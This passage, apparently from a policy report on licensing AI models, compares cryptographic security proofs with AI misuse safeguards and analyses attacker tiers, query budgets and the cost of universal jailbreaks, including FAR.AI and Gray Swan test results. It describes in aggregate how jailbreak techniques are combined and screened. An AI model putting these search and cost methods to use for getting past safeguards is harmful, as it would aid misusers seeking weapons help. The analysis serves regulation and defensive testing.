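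The EUCC also limits the claims that companies can make about unfamiliar technology. Outside exceptional cases, levels 4 and 5 are open only to smart cards, certain hardware security devices, and products covered by a few approved sets of requirements, all of which have agreed evaluation methods. By the same reasoning, a regulator should hesitate to certify that an AI model resists highly capable attackers before experts have agreed on how to test that.

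The smart card method suits even conventional software poorly. O'Donoghue (2026) listed the problems in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, written for an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices. The method concentrates on physical attacks against cards that are hard to update, whereas connected devices face mostly remote attacks and get regular patches. Evaluators have applied it to products it wasn't designed for because few accepted alternatives exist. O'Donoghue, who chairs the body's group of attack experts, also lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attack takes. An agent that does an expert's work could lower the time and expertise scores of many attacks.

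His worked example is an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor, which combined four vulnerabilities. Each would have earned only 6 to 8 points for identification by itself. But attackers rarely succeed against such systems, and nearly every known case needed several vulnerabilities, which suggests that the separate scores understate the difficulty of the whole attack. Common Criteria warns of the opposite error, where several weaknesses each look hard to exploit but one makes another easier. The same problem arises in scoring a jailbreak that has to get past a model's refusals, an input filter and an output filter. Adding up three separate scores would overstate the difficulty if one trick defeated all three safeguards, and scoring only the hardest would understate it if each needed its own discovery.

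### Limits that cover every method

Evaluators can score only the attacks somebody has thought of, whereas cryptographers can sometimes prove a limit on the chance of success of any attack within a given budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. In this approach, called concrete security, a scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if every attacker who computes for time t and makes q queries succeeds with probability at most ε. A query is a request to the system under attack, such as asking it to sign a message of the attacker's choice.

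The reference adversary is specified by only two numbers, t and q. It doesn't specify skill because the limit applies to the best possible program that runs in time t, whoever writes it.

Suppose a bank attaches a short tag to each payment instruction, which it computes with a secret key so that nobody else can forge an instruction. The attacker can obtain tags for q messages and wins by producing a valid tag for a new one. If the tags come from a cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 128 bits, a simplified version of a typical bound for short messages is:

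ε ≤ ε₀ + q²/2¹²⁸

The term ε₀ is how well anyone could distinguish the cipher from a truly random scrambling of blocks in roughly the same time. The other term accounts for chance coincidences among the q messages. After about a trillion queries (2⁴⁰), it is 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸, or roughly one in 280 trillion. After 2⁶⁴ queries it reaches 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything, so the bank needs a query budget that makes it change its key long before then.

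The proof turns one attack into another. If a program forged tags more often than the bound allows, a second program could run it and answer its queries using either the real cipher or a random scrambling. The forger would do noticeably better against the real cipher, so the second program could use the forger's success rate to tell the two apart. That would beat ε₀, which is by definition the best anyone can do, so the forging program cannot exist. Proofs for other systems work similarly from other hard problems, such as factoring very large numbers.

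A test result is much weaker than the proof. If a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for attempts of the kind the team made. The result doesn't cover a method discovered the following week, whereas the proof does as long as ε₀ is still small.

The proof covers attackers who send queries and perform computations, but not those who hold the bank's device and measure its power consumption to work out the key. Smart card laboratories spend much of their time on physical attacks like this, even when the card uses excellent cryptography. A regulator who relied on the bound alone would be assuming an adversary who cannot carry out such attacks.

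### Why misuse safeguards have no such proof

No comparable bound exists for an AI model's safeguards against misuse, partly because ε has no clear meaning without an exact definition of a successful attack. A computer can check whether a forged tag is valid, but whether an answer gives harmful help depends on what it means, what the user already knows and what the user will do with it. Several answers that are harmless on their own can also together give harmful help.

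Another obstacle is that the safeguards do not rest on a hard problem. The cryptographic proof shows that a forger would have to do something experts believe is infeasible. Nobody has shown that jailbreaking a model requires anything difficult. Training makes the model likely to refuse requests similar to the training examples, but does not guarantee that it will refuse others.

The bank also has an advantage over an AI developer because its system can reject everyone who does not have its secret key. A public AI model has to help strangers with chemistry or computer security while refusing a few of them, and honest and hostile users may send almost identical requests. Identity checks help, but they don't establish what a user intends.

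Researchers have proved some narrower results about filters. For example, some methods guarantee that if a filter catches a harmful request, it will still catch it after an attacker adds up to a certain number of words. This guarantee assumes a particular method of attack as well as a limit on resources, so an attacker can avoid it by rephrasing the request. A licence applicant could offer such a proof as evidence, but it could not replace testing.

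### When the hard problem turns out to be easier

Cryptographic bounds depend on assumptions too. Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard, and cryptographers think they are hard mainly because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. If someone finds a faster method, ε₀ rises. The theorem remains true, but its bound may then be too high to protect anyone.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not see an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot work out which security bounds are weaker than believed, or by how much. But a weakness in the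 mathematics is more basic than a programming mistake, because it affects even correctly written software.

The systems were just as weak before the discovery as after it. Like the published jailbreak, the discovery changed what attackers might be able to do without changing the product. A certificate that relied on the affected mathematics would have been wrong from the start, even if the evaluators had made no mistakes.

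There were other warnings that year. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. In late November, the company announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the newer mathematical puzzles meant to resist quantum computers (Ben-Sasson, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, 2026). The joint statement treats this algorithm as unrelated to the December weaknesses.

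Cryptography was fairly well prepared for the December findings because the US standards body NIST had already issued post-quantum standards. These are designed to resist quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had been several years away from moving to the new standards, and they brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. An AI developer whose safeguards fail, by contrast, may have no replacement ready, and a jailbreak might defeat both its filters and its refusals if they come from similar training.

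The companies defended their research by arguing that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also argues that such testing strengthens the field. This is a good reason to attack AI safeguards openly and often, but they do not yet have a record comparable to cryptography's. Mathematicians had studied some of the problems behind cryptography for decades, and AI models still found something they had missed. Safeguards on a new AI model may have faced only a few months of testing.

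Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening their models' safeguards to stop users from getting help developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. Until organisations move to the new standards, the security of some older systems will depend partly on how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

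## Attacker skill and resources

AI developers can't prove their safeguards secure the way cryptographers can prove a scheme secure, so they have to decide how capable a misuser the safeguards must stop. Several have published descriptions of this misuser, but they define "novice" differently, and most give little detail about that person's jailbreaking skill.

The AI Security Institute includes the choice of adversary in the first step of its five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. In the first step, a developer might turn its ban on using a model for cyber attacks into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The Institute considers it valuable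 for the developer to also state which threat actors it has in mind and what it is assuming.

A requirement that doesn't specify the attacker's skill and resources covers everyone from a teenager to a foreign intelligence service. The choice of attacker also affects which safeguards matter most. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful help, from access safeguards, which keep some people out altogether. A skilled jailbreaker mainly threatens system safeguards, while someone with a convincing false identity mainly threatens access safeguards.

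The Institute leaves the choice of actor to the developer. Developers have an interest in choosing a weak adversary, so a licensing authority that adopted the five steps would probably have to define the adversary itself.

### Seven tiers of cyber attacker

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an unusually detailed scale of attackers. The template is for arguing that a model is not good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. It defines uplift as help that lets someone attack as effectively as a person in a higher tier of the scale.

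| Tier | Skill | Money | Time | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | Commercial models and basic AI-enabled tools |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill but little or no knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | Commercial models and basic AI-enabled tools |
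| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience, such as a less skilled hacker for hire | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | Commercial models and basic AI-enabled tools |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 | Not stated | Commercial models and adapted security-testing tools |
| Cybersecurity expert | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
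| Moderately resourced state | Many specialists covering the whole field; includes companies that sell intrusion services | $1–10 million | Several months | Advanced tools, including specialised ones |
| Well-resourced state | Significant expertise across the whole field | $10 million–$1 billion | Years | Custom systems, possibly fine-tuned on private data |

The lowest tier and the two state tiers correspond to OC1, OC4 and OC5 in a scale of attackers by the research organisation RAND.

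The first four tiers have the same $1,000 budget and differ mainly in skill. The next defined tier has at least $1 million, and the tier in between is named but not defined. A criminal gang with $50,000 and two good specialists would fall into that gap. Budgets also vary between documents. The novice in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* can spend almost thirty times as much as anyone in the first four tiers.

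Measuring uplift in tiers can also miss an increase in the number of attacks. A model that let an apprentice attack fifty companies instead of one might not move him to a higher tier, although it would do a great deal of damage. Goemans and colleagues recognise this and call for a measure that includes the scale and frequency of attacks.

A regulator could borrow the tiers for testing safeguards, but the tests would have to include the strongest attacker the licence covers, because safeguards that stop a novice may do nothing against an expert. Goemans and colleagues instead start with the least sophisticated attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. The template also assumes that the model has no safeguards, so a data analyst only has to ask it for help. This is presumably why none of the tiers mentions skill at jailbreaking.

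### Misusers in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe misusers in their voluntary frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remained the foundation of the company's approach. In August the company used it to judge an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version.

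The table covers chemical and biological weapons, where the definitions are easiest to compare. A dash means the company's thresholds for these weapons do not specify the point.

| Developer | Skill | Money | Time | Access | Expressly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; individuals or small teams | — | Months, according to a risk report | Its products or stolen weights | Sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers, for weight theft |
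| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with support from recent PhDs from leading programmes | Millions of dollars | — | Its products or stolen weights | — |
| OpenAI | "Novice" for known threats, expert for novel ones | — | — | — | — |
| Google DeepMind | — | "Low to medium resourced" | — | — | — |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill; highly skilled groups | "Well-resourced" or "extensive" for the skilled groups | — | Depends on how it releases the model | None; includes states |

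Only Anthropic gives an approximate budget for any of these actors. The companies' terms for skill are also inconsistent. According to METR, OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft uses scientific or technical education as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor, while the technology company G42 describes a biological attacker with only introductory experience of the subject. A science graduate could therefore be a novice to OpenAI and medium-skilled to Microsoft. If a licence required safeguards to stop "novices" without defining the term, it would be unclear whether they had to stop such a graduate.

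The explicit exclusion in the table comes from a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic left sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers out of its claim about weight theft. Google DeepMind's phrase seems to leave out well-funded states too, but the threshold does not specify who should stop them.

Anthropic also separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that once models can replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and it describes the standard behind the current ones as mainly about people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". Even against people with basic technical backgrounds, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation but doesn't guarantee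 it, because attackers keep adapting. A licence condition based on the plan would specify a much weaker reference adversary than one based on the recommendation.

These definitions can also change quickly. When METR made its comparison in December 2025, Anthropic's stronger actor was a moderately resourced state programme. By July 2026 it was a team with millions of dollars. Anthropic lists five versions of its policy in 2026. The NRC, by contrast, needs a rule or an order to change the attacker that nuclear plants must defend against.

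Most of these descriptions concern the people a model might help, not the people who will attack its safeguards. Meta describes both. It tests its safeguards against "competent, incentivized adversaries", who use the best available jailbreaks when the model stays on Meta's servers. If Meta releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, it assumes these adversaries can also retrain it. The low-skilled cell Meta describes may therefore have highly skilled help in getting past the safeguards.

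Meta's illustrative pass mark is less demanding than this description suggests. On one test of biological requests, a model would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% under a typical set of attacks. Meta may raise these figures for riskier models. But a competent adversary can try again after a refusal, so a 40% rate would probably not delay him for long.

### Three skills behind the word "novice"

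Calling an attacker a "novice" doesn't specify which of three skills they lack: knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology or computer security; skill at jailbreaking; or the practical ability to carry out the harm, which may require laboratory experience, equipment and materials. An attacker may have one of these without the others, such as a hobbyist who posts jailbreaks online but knows no biology, or a good microbiologist who has never tried to get past a model's refusals.

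Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks separates two of these skills. The capability gain score measures how far the model's output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and whether it helps experts as well as novices. The ease of weaponisation score measures how much effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Other scores measure how many tasks the jailbreak works on and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional severity level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

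A summed score, like an attack potential score, does not show which skill the attacker needs. A regulator could keep the scores separate and set a level for each. Practical ability needs its own score, particularly in biology, where the attacker still has to do physical work that a chatbot cannot do. In a cyber attack, the model may write and run the code itself, so the attacker needs less practical skill.

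Some evidence suggests that technical skill alone is a poor guide to risk. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

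The account with the highest possible score belonged to an espionage campaign that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of cyber attacks, more than the median of 16 but similar to dozens of accounts with medium scores. The attackers stood out because they had built a system in which the model carried out many stages of the attack by itself. Below the level of states, the seven-tier scale hardly measures this skill in directing AI models.

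These results cover only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The score also includes the model's contribution, so an expert who needed little help might score low and still be very dangerous. The study is good evidence that unskilled people can be high-risk users of AI, but it does not show that they are as dangerous as skilled attackers.

### Hard cases

A novice needs almost no jailbreaking skill to copy a published jailbreak. Anthropic considers this the most likely way for someone to get sustained help with a chemical or biological weapon from its models. It is most concerned about universal jailbreaks that leave the quality of the answers largely intact. In its February report, it repeated an earlier estimate that such jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. It knew of none that had become public since May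 2025, although fixing those that testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped.

Anthropic's argument relies on the novice needing dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a day is of limited use. The company accepts that someone might instead obtain a detailed plan in a single session, and is less confident about its safeguards in that case. A definition of a novice therefore has to include how long he needs the model as well as what he knows. In a test, he should also have every jailbreak that an ordinary search would find that day.

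A novice can make up for a lack of jailbreaking skill with money if he can buy an unpublished jailbreak. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the seller would have to find customers who wouldn't report the jailbreak to the company for a reward, and the buyer would risk detection. This argument is reasonable for sales of the jailbreak itself, but weaker for sales of only the model's answers, because the customer never learns the method and so can't report it. A limit on the novice's budget restricts the jailbreaking skill he can buy only if the regulator knows what such help costs.

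Some people may not need a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the company's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological weapons filters on the platforms that contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Outside vendors screened them, but many could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", which appears to mean the less skilled of the company's two groups of chemical and biological attackers.

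The figures are about access and do not show that anyone misused it. But the filters were still off in February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that its protections met its standard for individuals and small teams. Even an accurate description of an attacker's skill would not have helped if the tests covered only the products that ordinary customers use.

An expert in biology who has never tried jailbreaking is hard to place on a single scale of skill. He may be no better than an amateur at getting past the filters, but he can do more with any answers he gets. Many of the jailbreaks testers found appeared to make Anthropic's models less capable, which the company counts as an extra protection. This probably protects less against an expert, who can recognise a wrong answer and fill in a missing step. He may also need fewer answers, and can ask about parts of his problem that look harmless.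 Anthropic thinks such questions are unlikely to provide significant help, because it designed its filters to limit this.

A biologist, a hobbyist jailbreaker and a laboratory technician might work together. Each is a novice in at least one of the three skills, but together they cover all three. Anthropic and Meta both include small groups, but they describe each group by a general level of skill, which could make this one look only moderately capable. A better definition would rate a group in each skill by its most skilled member. Meta also considers splitting a task between AI models, which could keep each company's filters from detecting its overall purpose. Groups do have a weakness that an individual lacks, because any member can make a mistake or inform the police.

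Finally, an attacker may have help from another AI model. It could teach him the subject, do some of the technical work, or search for jailbreaks automatically. Anyone defining his skill should therefore specify which AI tools he has, as Goemans and colleagues do. The baseline a regulator uses to measure uplift also matters, and companies use different ones. According to METR, OpenAI's threshold for known biological threats uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023.

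Anthropic, however, rates jailbreaks against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

Comparing a model with others already available makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it could weaken a licence. If several companies had equally dangerous models, each could claim that its own added nothing to what the others offered. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, though it also counts help that attackers can already get elsewhere. A regulator could use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and then test those safeguards against an attacker with current AI tools.

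### Red teams as stand-ins

Goemans and colleagues write that a study with human participants can represent real attackers only if the participants have similar skills and determination. A red team for misuse safeguards will rarely meet both conditions.

If experienced jailbreakers fail to get through a developer's safeguards, a novice working alone will probably fail too. Their success would not show that a novice could have found the same method, though he might be able to copy it. An attacker with millions of dollars may well be more capable than the red team. Anthropic aims for its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report weaknesses. This goal suggests that the internal team has not reached that level, so its failure to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence than the outsiders' failure.

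Pay affects who tests safeguards and what they report. A large reward attracts people who are much better at jailbreaking than a typical novice. But if criminals pay more than the developer, some of the best jailbreakers may sell their discoveries instead. The developer would then receive fewer reports and could conclude that its safeguards had improved just as attackers were getting better at breaking them. Anthropic recognises this problem and looks for black markets in jailbreaks and checks how many people are active in its programme. Paid testers also have a reason to stop when more work is unlikely to earn a reward, whereas a person set on causing harm may continue. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure on the developer could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly, which would make it look safer than it is.

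The law limits testers in ways that bias the results in both directions. They cannot use stolen accounts or buy help from criminals, so they may miss methods that a real attacker would try. They also cannot build a weapon to test the model's answers. If they count every convincing answer as a success, they will overstate the danger from people who lack the practical ability to use it.

Tests of a model's knowledge have a similar gap. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with questions about engineering harmless biological agents, as a substitute for questions about dangerous ones. The model scored 0.603, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. But Anthropic called this a weak signal because it was unclear what score would correspond to a real danger.

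A regulator could use different people to represent each skill. Experienced jailbreakers could look for new methods, novices could try published ones, and specialists could judge whether the answers would help someone with a given level of practical ability. The developer would then have to justify how it combined the results. Multiplying the success rates for each step would be wrong if people who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the next.

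## Query budgets, time and the cost of a jailbreak

An attacker can partly make up for a lack of skill by making more attempts. If a safeguard stops 999 attempts in 1,000, how well it protects depends on whether the attacker gets ten attempts or ten thousand. A reference adversary therefore needs a query budget as well as a skill level.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is:

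1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, this gives:

| Attempts (n) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The safeguard is the same in every row. The developer would have to cut p to about one in a million to limit an attacker with 10,000 attempts to a 1% overall chance of success.

In some tests, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against a recent model is much higher than 0.001. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in breaking AI models and uses the attacks in its own benchmarks. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of working in one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 6.2% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For fifty independent attempts, the formula puts the chance of at least one success at 77% and 96%, respectively. But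 a single success is worth much less to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula treats attempts as independent, but an attacker who learns something from a refusal can improve his next request, so his chance of success rises with practice.

Repeating a bad attack, on the other hand, may never work. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that works 1% of the time, and the other nine have methods that never work. The average success rate is still 0.001. After ten attempts each, about 1% of the attackers have succeeded, as the formula predicts, so a short test could not distinguish this case from one where every attempt has the same 0.001 chance of success. After 1,000 attempts each, only 10% have succeeded instead of 63%, and more attempts with the same methods won't help the rest.

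The average success rate of jailbreak attempts can be misleading. In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. If each participant had sent the average of more than 1,200 messages with the same chance of success, practically everyone would have broken a model. Only 1,179 people did, about a quarter. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, so persistence may explain part of the gap and skill the rest.

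The safeguards also change during an attack. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models' scores vary from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). An attacker's chance of success may therefore fall sharply within a day.

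A regulator who sets a query budget also has to decide whose queries count toward it. If 500 people make 20 attempts each and share what they learn, their combined budget is close to 10,000 queries.

### Turning queries into money and time

Developers can limit queries with bans, identity checks and rate limits, but each is weak by itself. A rate limit only slows the attacker down. A ban does little if the attacker can open another account in a minute. An identity check makes new accounts harder to open, but this matters only if bans force the attacker to keep replacing old ones.

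In a hypothetical case, an attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability p = 0.001 needs 1,000 attempts on average. If nobody bans him, these cost $50 at five cents each and take ten days under a rate limit of 100 attempts a day.

If the developer bans each account after 20 attempts on average, the attacker needs 50 accounts. At $1 per account, his total cost rises only to $100. He can also run several accounts at once, so the rate limit hardly matters. If an identity check raises the cost of an account to $100 and the wait to two days, he spends $5,050, and opening the accounts one after another takes him 100 days. This delay matters too, because some attackers will lose interest or make a mistake.

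The query budget depends on detection, because a developer can ban someone only for attempts it notices. Attackers whose requests look innocent therefore have a larger budget than clumsy ones. The budget counts only requests to the licensed model, and someone who has already developed a jailbreak against another company's model may need very few of those.

### FAR.AI's tests of four models

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has estimated what a jailbreak costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four flagship models in tests that ended in mid-July: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers sent requests through the companies' developer interfaces, so an attack had to get past any filters around the model as well as the model's own refusals.

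All the attacks were static. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested a sample. The software drew 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer used knowledge of what tends to work to put together another 500, without tailoring them to any particular model.

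The team tried to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information with little or no legitimate use, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

Trying every attack with every request on all four models would have taken more than two million requests. The team therefore tested in three stages and judged each attack separately for each model and domain.

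| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack that passed the third stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain. The early stages probably screened out few universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the first eight requests.

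Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details the team expected. The team compared the graders with human judgements of 600 answers and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. The totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, so the results do not measure uplift.

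| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The table counts each attack once if it was universal in at least one domain. Expertise raised the share of attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2% to 46%. Random and expert-built attacks did best in the same domains, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. A skilled attacker therefore finds more working attacks within the same query budget, and a regulator who specified the number of queries but not the attacker's skill could misjudge the danger by a factor of ten or more.

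Repeating requests without a jailbreak had a small effect. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

Biology was the best-protected domain. None of the random attacks was a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. None of the expert-built attacks was one for Grok 4.5 either, although ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works across every domain.

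### How the cost estimate works

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. Each is the amount the team spent on random attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be near copies of each other.

Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who works through random attacks one at a time. He tries each on 8 requests and drops it unless it succeeds on at least half. He tests the survivors on 103 requests in total and stops when one passes. With that many requests, he has only a 5% chance of accepting an attack that works exactly 75% of the time, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. In simplified notation, his expected cost is:

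Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × R

c is the average price of a request and s is the share of attacks that survive the first check, so the term in square brackets is the average number of requests per attack. V is the number of attacks in the sample and W is the number expected to pass both checks, so V ÷ W is the number the attacker has to try. R corrects for near copies. It equals 1 if the successful attacks have nothing in common and rises as they overlap, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas.

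Suppose a request costs five cents, 10% of attacks survive the first check, 20 in 1,000 pass both, and R is 1.5. The attacker then sends an average of 17.5 requests per attack and tries 50 attacks, or 75 after multiplying by R. The total is about 1,300 requests, which cost about $66.

The team's own estimates were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
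|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain, at $24. In the second estimate, cyber is the model's most expensive domain apart from biology.

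The team also varied its assumptions. The order of the models never changed, but the dollar figures changed a lot. Grok 4.5's median cost across the five domains rose from $164 under the standard assumptions to $925 if the attacker skipped the first check, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from $393 to $3,300. The cost also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the full test, which ranged from 21 to 441 requests depending on how small a difference the attacker wanted to detect.

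Oddly, raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90% lowered the estimated cost, because the attacker needed fewer requests to confirm that an attack had passed. A more reliable jailbreak ought to cost more, so the figures are better for ranking models than for estimating actual costs. Timm and colleagues similarly note that the estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and that for anyone else they show only relative difficulty.

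The formula also leaves out the attacker's time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. If a $100 account lasts for 20 requests, as in the earlier example, bans add $5 to the price of each request. The $66 jailbreak then costs about $6,600, although the model is no more resistant to each attack. A licence condition such as "at least $10,000 to jailbreak" would mean little unless the regulator also specified how to calculate the figure and which costs to include.

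### What a failure to find jailbreaks means

None of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With 95% confidence, the true share of such attacks that are universal jailbreaks is below about 0.3%. If it were 0.3%, the chance of drawing none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives this upper bound approximately.

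This limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same 67 techniques. The result is good evidence that universal jailbreaks for these two models are hard to find by random search, but as many as 300,000 could still exist, which is 0.3% of the 100 million combinations.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning. When no attack succeeds, W is close to zero and the formula gives an almost unlimited cost, so the team sets W to about three. This makes $14,200 a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of attacks were universal jailbreaks, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 attempts. The limit is also the same wherever the team found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5, so it mostly reflects how many attacks the team tried. It can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

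Whether a cost of $14,200 is reassuring depends on the reference adversary's budget. That amount is far more than the $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues allow their four least capable types of cyber attacker, but less than half of what the novice in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* can spend.

The result for biology is less certain because the graders missed a third of the successful answers in that domain. If they had missed a third of every attack's successes, even a perfect jailbreak would have scored only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors cannot have been that uniform, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 passed in biology, but they may have hidden some jailbreaks. This is less of a concern for Anthropic and OpenAI, because people who checked 200 answers from the companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found no successful jailbreaks.

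The 500 expert-built attacks were not a random sample, so the 0.3% calculation cannot be repeated for them. Their failure against Claude Fable 5 is still informative, because most of them worked on Grok 4.5. An expert who concentrated on Claude Fable 5 and learned from each refusal might do better.

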